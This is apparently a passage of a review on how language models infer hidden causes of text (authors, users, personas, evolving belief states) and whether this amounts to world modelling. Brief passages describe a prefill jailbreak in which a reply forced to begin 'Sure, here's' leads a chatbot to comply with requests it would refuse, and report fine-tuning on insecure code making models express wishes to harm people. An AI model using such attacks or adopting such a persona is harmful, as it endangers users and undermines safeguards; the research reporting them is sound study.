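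Regression on functions defined by a small neural network was an exception. The latent there consists of all that network's weights, and the true formula performed poorly. Mittal and colleagues think the weights are too hard to infer from a few examples. If so, comparing similar cases may work better.

The bottleneck did make the networks easier to interpret. When the researchers changed the summary to represent a different latent, the predictions changed as they should have. They couldn't do this in the ordinary transformer, where any such information may be spread over many layers and positions. The prediction stage therefore depends on the latent, and the information would count as used in an ablation test. But the stage has not learned a rule for using that information that works outside its training range.

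## Inferring the author

The author looks more like a thing in the world than any other document-level latent does. A topic can be little more than a list of word frequencies, but an author knows some things, is wrong about others and writes for a reason. Riechers and colleagues propose a hierarchy of ambiguities in which the author comes after language and genre, so inferring the author should usually take more text than inferring either of those.

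### Text caused by beliefs and goals

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the premise that people write to communicate something, and that what they intend to communicate comes from their beliefs about the world and their desires about how it should be. A language model is given only the words. But someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, so a model that infers the author's beliefs will predict the rest of the text better. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

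A toy encyclopedia illustrates both claims. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and a third type believes everything in both. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no byline. Andreas trained a recurrent network on 10,000 articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only the third type. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state over A-type articles, the network wrote A-type articles 89% of the time.

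If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, 98% is the highest accuracy any reader could reach. The third type of author starts with five statements from the same set one time in 16, and such an article looks exactly like one by an A-type or B-type author. About 2% of all articles are therefore misleading. But a reader can reach 98% just by noticing whether both kinds of statement have appeared. Because an author here is only a set of statements, the experiment can't distinguish inferring beliefs from keeping track of statements.

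For real models, Andreas relies on earlier work, including the sentiment neuron. The evidence about goals comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the web is false. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither contained the answers. The model could evidently give more correct answers than it usually did. The test doesn't show that it represented anyone's goals, since careful answers and the phrase "Professor Smith" may occur in similar documents. Andreas says that the evidence covers limited aspects of beliefs and desires. It remains a conjecture that models have a general representation of an author's mind and use it to work out what to write.

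### Personal details from posts

Language models can infer a lot about an author from text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight personal attributes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 85.5% right on its first guess. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

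After software removed every place name and other direct reference it could detect, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right. Anonymisation lowered accuracy from 85% to 44% for the attributes that people had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest, because those clues were in dialect and context, which the software didn't remove.

The "correct" answers were the researchers' own judgements from the profiles, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers and leave out attributes that people couldn't guess. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the attributes and its reasoning, and a model that can profile an author on request may not do so when it is only continuing a text.

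*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from a model's internal state, without access to their text or names. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. So the model's state retains information about age, though estimates based on word counts might have been as accurate.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

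In a conversation, the most interesting author is often the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real conversations labeled with these traits were hard to find, so they had language models play users of each kind. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

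They then pushed the activations towards one kind of user or its opposite and compared how the chatbot answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot normally offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's class to "low", it said there were no direct flights.

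*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked how much of the probes' success the text alone could explain. A classifier that used only counts of short strings in the conversations scored 92% to 98%, about the same as the probes. The role-played users were written to reveal their attributes, so a probe could add almost nothing. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. The interventions are better evidence, although pushing activations towards "low social class" might just make words about cheap travel more likely.

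Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which supplied kinds of users rare in ordinary chats. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as the user's education or trust in AI, and recorded the probabilities of its answers. The target was therefore the model's own estimate of the user, whether or not it was right. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. Adding these numbers to the activations of a copy that had not seen the conversation made the copy give the same answers.

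Changing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B switched its answer about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for editing the activations directly and 13% for a random change. Training had selected the numbers for their effect on such answers, which explains some of this success. Changing the user's apparent intent also changed whether a model refused an identically worded harmful request, which is more informative. The edits were not very precise, because they also switched answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Some spillover is expected under Bayes' rule, since learning a person's age should also change an estimate of their income.

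The study also shows how easily a probe can come to rely on the wording of its training examples. Probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.43 on natural conversations.

### Truthfulness as a trait of authors

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models separate truth from falsehood partly by inferring a type of author. Encyclopedias and public health agencies tend to be right about many subjects and to have similar writing styles. A model that groups such sources together can predict that one of them will be right about a subject even if the model has never seen that source cover it.

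Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a probe could predict if an answer would be truthful before the model, Alpaca, had written any of it. Using activations from the question alone, the probe scored about 65%, only slightly above chance. They think it picked up the question's style or its false assumptions. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions then raised the share of truthful answers to others from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the model must have learned something general, but that could partly be a habit of answering "no", which is often correct because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

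An arithmetic experiment removes the problem of style. Each invented operator had a true and a false meaning, and each "author" was represented by a single token and tended to use one meaning or the other. When the training data contained authors who were truthful about every operator, a small transformer correctly predicted that a new, consistently truthful author would be truthful about an operator it had not seen that author use. When each training author was truthful about a different set of operators, the model failed to generalise in this way. The model can thus learn truthfulness as a trait if authors differ in how truthful they are but each is consistent across operators. But the token identified the author, so the model never had to infer the author from text.

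Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the network's final layer, much more accurately than they recovered the answer to an unrelated sum. The model seems to work out the answer each kind of author would give before favouring one, much as in the mixture equation.

### When the model is writing

When a model generates a document itself, it adds each sampled word to its context, where the word looks the same as evidence about the author. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can lead to "self-delusion". In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and a model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model then picks a box at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that this box contains the prize.

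The same thing can happen with the two authors who differ in how often they write "whilst". Suppose a program drafts a letter for a user who is equally likely to be either of them, and the first word it samples is "whilst". By the usual calculation, the probability that the user is the first author rises from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the user has typed nothing.

The user now types "gotten", which the second author is four times as likely to use. Let *a* be the program's word and *o* the user's. Treating both as evidence gives

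$$P(D\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(D)\,P(a\mid D)\,P(o\mid D,a),$$

so the odds on the first author are 1 × 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the probability is 0.50. The program's own word has cancelled the only real evidence. The correct calculation treats *a* as something the program did, written do(*a*), and leaves out its likelihood:

$$P(D\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(D)\,P(o\mid D,a).$$

The odds are then 1/4, and the probability that the user is the first author is 0.20.

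These updates average out over many drafts, but within each long draft the program becomes nearly certain of an author chosen by chance. This is useful in fiction because it keeps the narrator consistent. A program that ignored its own words would keep giving "whilst" a probability of 0.0125 and mix the two authors' habits. Ortega and colleagues recommend picking one author at random, with probabilities set by the outside evidence, and then writing as that author would.

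Pretraining teaches a network to treat earlier words as evidence about the author, because the same author usually wrote the words it has to predict. Chat formats mark whose turn it is, so the network can tell its own words from the user's. Ortega and colleagues also show that suitable training can teach a network to treat its outputs as actions rather than as evidence. Attackers can still easily exploit the tendency to treat earlier words as evidence. If they get a chatbot's reply to begin with "Sure, here's", the rest often complies with a request that the chatbot would otherwise refuse.

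### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use that attack to illustrate a broader theory from the AI company Anthropic. According to this theory, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

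The theory explains some odd fine-tuning results. Models trained to insert security flaws into code when users didn't request them may go on to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but the same sort of character might do both. The wider effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, as Bayes' rule would predict. Suppose a malicious programmer adds an unrequested flaw 30% of the time and a helpful programmer does so 0.3% of the time. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 100. If the user requests the flaw, both programmers would supply it, so the odds don't change.

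Activations provide evidence too. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls this broad misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors found directions in the activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Moving the activations along one of these directions produces the trait, and prompts and fine-tuning can both shift a model along it. Another direction, which separates the Assistant from other characters, already exists after pretraining, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their theory.

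Other findings fit less well. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. When heads meant a task that Claude tends to prefer and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, the model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its pretrained predecessor usually gave each side about 50%. A character's preferences don't affect a coin toss, so they shouldn't affect the predictions of a model that only predicts text. The later training had therefore done more than select which character speaks in the Assistant's turns. Later training also creates some new features, though they made up under 1% of the total in one study.

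Marks and colleagues can explain these results by supposing that the Assistant's traits leak into other text. They attribute errors unlike a human's, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model that simulates its character badly. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. The researchers themselves don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. Game-playing programs have learned through trial and error to pursue goals, with no human characters to draw on, so extensive training of this kind might give language models goals that belong to no character.

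### Evidence in the prompt and changes to the prior

Prompting and fine-tuning can both make a model write like a particular character, but only fine-tuning changes the probability the model gives that character at the start of every conversation. Suppose a model starts each conversation giving a malicious character a probability of 1%. A prompt with text 20 times as likely to come from that character raises this to 17%, but the next conversation starts again at 1%. Fine-tuning on equally strong evidence could raise the starting probability to 17% in every conversation. The same prompt would then raise it to 80%.

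If fine-tuning changes only the prior, the characters should stay the same, and enough contrary evidence in a prompt should restore the old behaviour. But fine-tuning can also change a character, for example by teaching the Assistant a new skill, or add one that pretraining never contained. Joshi and colleagues' results look more like a change in the prior, since a quarter of the fine-tuning examples worked about as well as all of them. Arora and colleagues' fine-tuning results on the synthetic corpus also fit this pattern. The coin toss result suggests that fine-tuning changes something else too, because a new prior over who plays the Assistant should not affect the model's prediction of a coin that a user tosses. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning.

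### Style, or beliefs and goals?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that models infer anyone's beliefs or goals. Writing style is correlated with age, class and opinion, and a predictor can use these correlations without representing a person. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that fairly simple classifiers could infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. For attributes like age, such correlations may be enough to explain the results.

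*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how models infer an author's age, using texts whose authors' ages were on record but whose style went against the stereotype for that age. Six leading models misjudged who had written what, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This suggests that they relied heavily on how formal the writing was. In ordinary text, formal writing is evidence of an older author, so these errors aren't a failure of Bayesian inference, and a model that understands people very well could make them too.

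Another approach is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. Garg did this with probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the published probes were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance. The models therefore encode something about truth beyond the wording. Researchers could test probes for authors in a similar way, by training them on what people say about their work and testing them on letters about gardening. If a probe still worked, it wouldn't be relying on particular words, but it might be detecting a general style.

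Unlike style, beliefs and goals combine to determine what a character does. Suppose a story's narrator wants to reach Bristol by noon and believes that the trains are on strike, so the narrator should take the coach. If an experimenter changes only the belief, the narrator should take the train. But if the narrator wants to stay at home, changing the belief should make no difference. The experimenter could test for this pattern by editing the beliefs and goals in the model's activations, keeping the style fixed and using combinations that are unlikely to occur in training. A model that worked out actions from beliefs and goals would produce the pattern, but a store of correlations between styles and phrases would not. The editing experiments on users and characters change one trait at a time, so they don't show whether models combine beliefs and goals in this way.

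## Fixed causes and changing states

A narrator's dialect usually stays the same throughout a story, but the narrator's beliefs may change. For example, the traveller who takes the coach to Bristol because of a rail strike could hear on the way that the strike is over. A reader has to infer both dialect and belief from the narrator's words, but only the evidence about the belief can go out of date, so Bayes' rule applies to the two differently.

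### Two update rules

A document-level latent is a fixed cause, so each new token only reweights the latent's possible values by how probable each value made that token, as in the two-author example.

An evolving state needs an extra step, because it may have changed since the last token. Let *b(s)* be the probability of state *s* after the last token, and *T(s → s′)* the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′*. The predictor first moves its probabilities forward, then weighs the new token *x* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

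$$\bar b(s')=\sum_s b(s)\,T(s\to s'),\qquad b_{\text{new}}(s')\;\propto\;\bar b(s')\;p(x\mid s').$$

Statisticians call repeating these two steps filtering. In the ice-cream diary, the forward step made a hot first day only weak evidence for a hot second day. If the state never changes, the forward step has no effect and only the rule for a fixed cause remains, so a fixed cause is a special case of a changing state.

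### AAB and BAA

Suppose a hidden value is A or B with equal probability, and each token matches the true value with probability 0.8. If the value is fixed, every A multiplies the odds on A by 4 and every B divides them by 4. The sequences AAB and BAA both give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80 for A.

Now suppose the value stays the same from one token to the next with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips. The table shows the probability that the current value is A.

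| Step | AAB | BAA |
|---|---|---|
| After the first token | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Moved forward | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| After the second token | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Moved forward | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| After the third token | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The counts of A and B are enough to infer a fixed value, but the order matters if the value can flip, because the latest token is the best evidence of the current value. The probability also depends on which moment we ask about. After BAA, the probability that the value is A now is 0.84, but the probability that it was A at the start is only 0.56.

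A model can usually identify a fixed cause by reading more of the document. In this example, each token provides an average of 1.2 bits of evidence for the true value, so about 17 tokens are typically enough for odds of a million to one. If the value can flip, even an endless run of As never raises the probability of A above 0.965.

Early evidence also fades if the value can flip, but not if it is fixed. Suppose one reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 on A and another with odds of 4 to 1 against. If the value is fixed, each token multiplies both readers' odds by the same factor, so the first reader's odds are always 16 times the second's. If the value can flip, each forward step shrinks the gap between their log odds by at least a fifth, so after ten tokens the first reader's odds are at most 1.35 times the second's. A predictor that sees only the last ten tokens can therefore track a flipping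 value almost perfectly, but it misses useful evidence about a fixed one.

### Documents with both

Most documents have both fixed and changing latents. A recipe has one author, but the state of the dish changes with every instruction. If each ergodic component has its own hidden states, as in a construction by Crutchfield, exact prediction means updating the probabilities of pairs of component and state after each observation, where transitions never change the component. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a language model similarly has to infer which user is writing and that user's current state.

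The two inferences depend on each other. The likelihood of a token under a fixed cause *D* is an average over the states the text might be in:

$$p(x\mid D,\text{past})=\sum_s p(x\mid s,D)\;\bar b(s\mid D).$$

We learn little about a cook from the word "salt" when it appears while the cook is boiling water for pasta, but much more when it appears after the cook has served dessert.

### Belief states as points in a triangle

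A belief state is the posterior over an evolving state at one point in a text. With three possible hidden states, it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. We can draw it as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and each new token moves the point.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. The exact belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal within a triangle, because the same three updates apply repeatedly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the network's final layer to this triangle, and the same fractal appeared. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the map sent every point to the centre, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the pattern.

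In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that encoded only its next prediction would produce the same picture. In other processes, different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. Suppose a sequence repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and a reader starts at an unknown position. After "01", the random bit must come next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the pattern's 0 or its 1. The next token has a 1/2 chance of being 0 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second.

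The researchers therefore also used a process with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² for distances between next-token predictions was only 0.31. This is good evidence that the network encoded more than its next prediction. The beliefs could be decoded only from all the layers together.

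The study did not intervene on the network's belief states, so its results don't show that the network uses them to make predictions. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task without a linear code, so such a code isn't inevitable.

### How attention approximates filtering

Filtering is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this. Its attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The sum is only an approximation, because Bayes' rule multiplies evidence. The rest of the layer then converts it into something close to the exact belief.

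A token's weight falls exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the hidden state's transition probabilities. If the probability of moving to each of the other two states is 0.15, the weight is multiplied by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 at each step. For the value that flips with probability 0.1, the factor is 0.8. For a fixed cause it is 1, so distant tokens would count as much as recent ones.

More training improves the approximation, up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The error in the decoded beliefs and the excess loss both fell roughly as a power law in training time. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the belief error later rose and seemed to level off above zero. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network settles on a nearby approximation because a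 finite transformer can't express the exact posterior.

### Three kinds of data, three predicted contents

The ideal content of a network's embedding also depends on whether the latents are fixed or evolving. Zhang and colleagues identified this content for three kinds of data and trained a three-layer transformer on each.

| Data | Predicted content | What a linear probe recovered |
|---|---|---|
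| Numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread | Summary statistics of the numbers so far | Close estimates of both parameters |
| Tokens from a hidden Markov model with four states | Posterior over the next hidden state | 90.8% accuracy |
| Points from one of 784 rectangles of equal-width blocks | Posterior over the rectangles | 87.3% accuracy after 20 points, 99.5% after 50 |

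The normal distribution and the rectangle stay fixed throughout a sequence, while the hidden Markov model's state changes. When the inputs were numbers, the embedding at the tenth position encoded the tenth number exactly but the other nine only noisily, so the network had not simply memorised its input.

For the hidden Markov model, the probe recovered the posterior over the next state more accurately (squared error 0.011) than the posterior over the current state (0.066). This fits the theory, since prediction requires the belief after the forward step. The probe was also less accurate at recovering the latest state in the most likely history, at 80.8%.

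The rectangle result needs a more cautious reading because the embedding has only 128 numbers, so it can't store 784 independent probabilities. The network may instead have encoded the highest and lowest coordinates so far and the number of points, which together contain the same information as the posterior.

### Several hidden parts

Tracking several latents jointly can require many dimensions. Five hidden parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief has 242 free dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief if the parts remain independent given the tokens.

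In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such data, with one token for each combination of the five parts' outputs. About 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations. The theory predicted 10 for separate beliefs about the parts and 135 for a joint belief. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the exact beliefs about the parts depend on each other. Early in training, the networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions, even though this reduced accuracy. When the noise was strong, the activations expanded into more dimensions later in training.

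*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other's actions. Linear probes recovered the belief state for each of two agents with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the network's belief about one agent moved its prediction about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new belief, although this did not work for every process. In a separate experiment that hid one agent's actions, the exact belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the network's activations also spread over more dimensions.

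A fixed cause and an evolving state won't always separate this neatly. If an author's temperament determines how often their mood changes, evidence about the mood is also evidence about the temperament. All the parts in these experiments were evolving states, so the results don't show how networks handle a fixed cause and an evolving state together.

### Pretrained models and short memories

Large language models can learn hidden Markov models from a prompt. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 processes without further training. The models' accuracy approached that of an algorithm given the true parameters, but more slowly when the hidden state changed rarely or the process was more random. When the state changed quickly, a predictor given the parameters but only the recent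 tokens did nearly as well as the best possible one. Good predictions on such data are therefore weak evidence that a model is filtering over the whole text.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activations of six open-weight models as they read 20,000 letters from each of 40 processes. The models had to infer both the fixed rules of each process and its current hidden state. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off, which suggests that the models had mostly learned the rules by then. Linear probes on the later tokens recovered the belief state with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

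Shuffled and random beliefs gave very low scores, but Qwen3.5-9B predicted only about as well as a predictor that used just the last few tokens, typically three to five and at most 11. The researchers also ran the probes on sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before. Those scores were surprisingly high in three of the four families of processes, so some of the fit does not come from long-range filtering. The original sequences still gave higher scores for most processes. In the Wing and Strata families, the activations also contained more information about beliefs than the next-token probabilities did.

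When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions with another, the predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect. Since a belief determines the next-token probabilities, the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They decoded the intermediate results of several algorithms from Qwen-3-1.7B, then edited those results to see which ones affected the output. A "soft n-gram", which applies weights learned from the whole prompt to a short window of recent tokens, had the strongest effect overall. The weights can capture the fixed rules of the process, and the window provides evidence about its current state.

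One control was a bigram, which predicts from the last token alone. Its predictions were easy to decode everywhere, but editing them had almost no effect when the process changed slowly and its tokens were noisy. Another model, OLMo-2-1B, encoded the exact belief well, but replacing its activations entirely did not steer the output as expected. Dai and colleagues conclude that these models approximate filtering with a finite window, even when a longer memory would lower the loss. This is compatible with the belief geometry that Balcells and colleagues found, because a window of recent tokens gives nearly the same belief as the full text if older evidence quickly loses relevance.

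### A drifting topic and a changed mind

Whether a topic counts as fixed depends on the length of the text. If the topic persists from one sentence to the next with probability 0.99, a 20-sentence article has an 83% chance of staying on one topic throughout. A book with thousands of sentences will change topic many times, although its author and perhaps its overall subject stay the same.

A reader's estimate of a latent can also change even when the latent stays the same. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model after each sentence of a story how well various emotions and genres described the story. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again after a rescue. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded before the question, and editing those activations changed the ratings.

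The mood of that story changes, but a story's genre may be fixed while the reader is still working it out. The ratings can't distinguish these cases, and a sadness rating of 7 out of 10 may reflect certainty that a story is fairly sad. Predictable drift would be more informative, because a calibrated reader can't expect their estimate of a fixed genre to move in a particular direction, but can expect the mood of a fairy tale to improve by the end.

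Suppose a narrator writes four sentences supporting a war and then four opposing it, and each sentence matches the narrator's current opinion with probability 0.8. If the opinion is fixed, the evidence cancels out, and the probability that the narrator opposes the war is 0.50. If the opinion has a 0.1 probability of flipping between sentences, the probability that the narrator opposes the war by the last sentence is 0.95.

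The same sentences are evidence about which description is right. They are about 13 times as likely if the narrator's opinion can flip as if it is fixed, but only about twice as likely as if the narrator is steadily ambivalent, with each sentence equally likely to support or oppose the war. The narrator's tendency to change their mind is itself a fixed cause, and eight sentences provide little evidence about it.

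### A chess game between two players

In chess, the changing state is easier to infer than the fixed cause. The board changes with every move, but *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) notes that the changes are deterministic, so the record of moves determines the position exactly. The players' skill stays roughly constant during a game, but the moves give only statistical evidence of it.

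*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found both kinds of latent variable in one network. Karvonen trained a 16-layer transformer to predict the next character in records of 16 million games between people. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. The probes also distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network.

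The network also used this information. When Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal board without changing the record of the game, 92% of its next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41% without the edit. Board information was clearest in the middle and later layers, and skill information in the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes possible moves and estimates the players' skill in parallel, then uses the skill estimate to choose among the moves. This would fit how the two inferences depend on each other, since whether a queen sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder depends on the position.

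The skill behind the moves can change during a game. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the network won 16.7% of them against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Shifting its activations towards high skill raised this to 43.2%, whereas the same change in games from the normal starting position raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen's explanation is that the random moves looked like those of weak players, so the network continued to predict weak play. If so, it treated skill as a fixed cause even though the source of the moves had changed.

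## Does inferring a document's hidden cause count as modelling the world?

Karvonen's chess network tracked the board and estimated the players' skill. Its representation of the board seems a clear case of a world model, since each piece has a place and the rules determine how the places change. An estimate of skill has no such structure. Researchers disagree about whether inferring a fixed cause such as skill counts as modelling the world, partly because they define "world model" in different ways.

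### Definitions of a world model

Under the most permissive definition of "world model", the world can be the hidden states of any process that could have generated the data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses the term this way for abstract processes that only produce tokens.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, ask for more. Their definition starts from a world *w*, such as a reviewer with opinions, which produces a text α(*w*). The network turns the text into activations *f*(α(*w*)). A world model is a simplified description φ(*w*), such as whether the reviewer is pleased, that a simple function *g* can recover from the activations:

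$$g\big(f(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w).$$

In practice the two sides only need to match approximately. The function *g* is often linear, as in most probes. The description φ also has to be simple, or at least something a person could explain, because otherwise any pattern in the activations would count.

Trivial cases can still meet this definition, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input, and "emergent" if no equally simple function could read it from the output. It is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way, and "local" if it works only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues count the sentiment neuron as a causal model of the reviewer's state of mind. They don't require a network to simulate what happens next, and they don't accept accurate behaviour as sufficient,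 since a lookup table could produce it.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) look only at a model's behaviour. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both (the compression test). If they lead to different states, the continuations it allows should differ in the right way (the distinction test).

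*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers only approximations of how the physical world changes from state to state.

### An argument in six premises

Someone who thinks that latent inference is world modelling could argue as follows:

1. Text comes from hidden causes, such as authors and the events they describe.
2. Ideal prediction weighs these causes by their posterior probabilities.
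3. Trained networks come close to ideal prediction.
4. They do so by representing the causes.
5. The causes are things in the world.
6. Representing things in the world is enough for a world model.

The best case for this view rests on editing experiments as well as low loss. Researchers have edited a network's internal representation of a chessboard and its estimates of hidden states, and the predictions changed to match. A news report mentions flooded streets because streets flooded. If a network infers the flood from the first paragraph and uses that inference to predict the second, it is hard to say what else a model of the flood would have to do.

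But all six premises have to hold for the same latent. So far, the evidence that networks approach ideal prediction is mostly from coin flips and artificial processes, while the examples of causes that are clearly in the world come from ordinary text.

### A cause or a summary of predictions?

De Finetti's theorem only weakly supports the claim that text has hidden causes, because its latent variable may be just a convenient summary of the predictions, as it is for the Pólya urn. The same may be true of a network's internal representations, since Zhang and colleagues showed that a perfect predictor needs only a predictive sufficient statistic.

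But we have evidence besides the text about where documents come from. Suppose two anonymous letters have similar wording, and postal records show that one person sent both. Unlike a summary of word frequencies, the shared sender explains the similarity and lets us predict things outside the letters, such as whose fingerprints are on the envelopes. So we can safely treat authors as real causes, but we have much less reason to do so for a latent that we know only from fitting a mixture to text. And even if a document has a real author, the network may be inferring something else.

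### Different causes, identical text

Many different sets of hidden causes lead to the same ideal predictions. Suppose documents are British or American and formal or informal, with all four combinations equally common. We could describe each document by its country and its formality, or by its country and whether it is "matched", meaning British and formal or American and informal. Both descriptions use two yes-or-no latents and lead to the same four sources, so their predictions are identical.

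Riechers, Elliott and Shai give a more surprising example, a process that a single quantum bit can generate but that would require a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states. They trained transformers and LSTMs on its output using ordinary computers, and the networks' activations became arranged like the beliefs of an observer tracking the quantum bit. The networks had learned the compact description, which is useful for prediction but is not evidence that a quantum bit produced the tokens.

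Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a partial answer to this problem. They prove that, under certain conditions, a network's final representation of a text *x* is approximately

$$\mathbf f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c_1\mid x),\,\dots,\,\log p(c_\ell\mid x)\big]+\mathbf b,$$

where *c*₁ to *c_ℓ* are the possible combinations of concepts, *A* is a fixed matrix and **b** is a fixed vector. The representation is then a linear function of the log posterior, which would explain why linear probes and edits so often work.

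The theorem doesn't settle which concepts are real. "Country and formality" and "country and matching" have the same four combinations, so it applies equally to both. The matrix can also discard information, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and no linear map can keep that many numbers separate in a few thousand activations. The theorem also assumes that the text almost determines the concepts, which is doubtful for an author's private beliefs.

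Other identifiability results compare networks with each other. According to *All or None* (2024), earlier work showed that if two models have the same next-token distribution, representations of the same dimension and sufficiently varied outputs, their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Two networks could have representations this similar and both use "matching".

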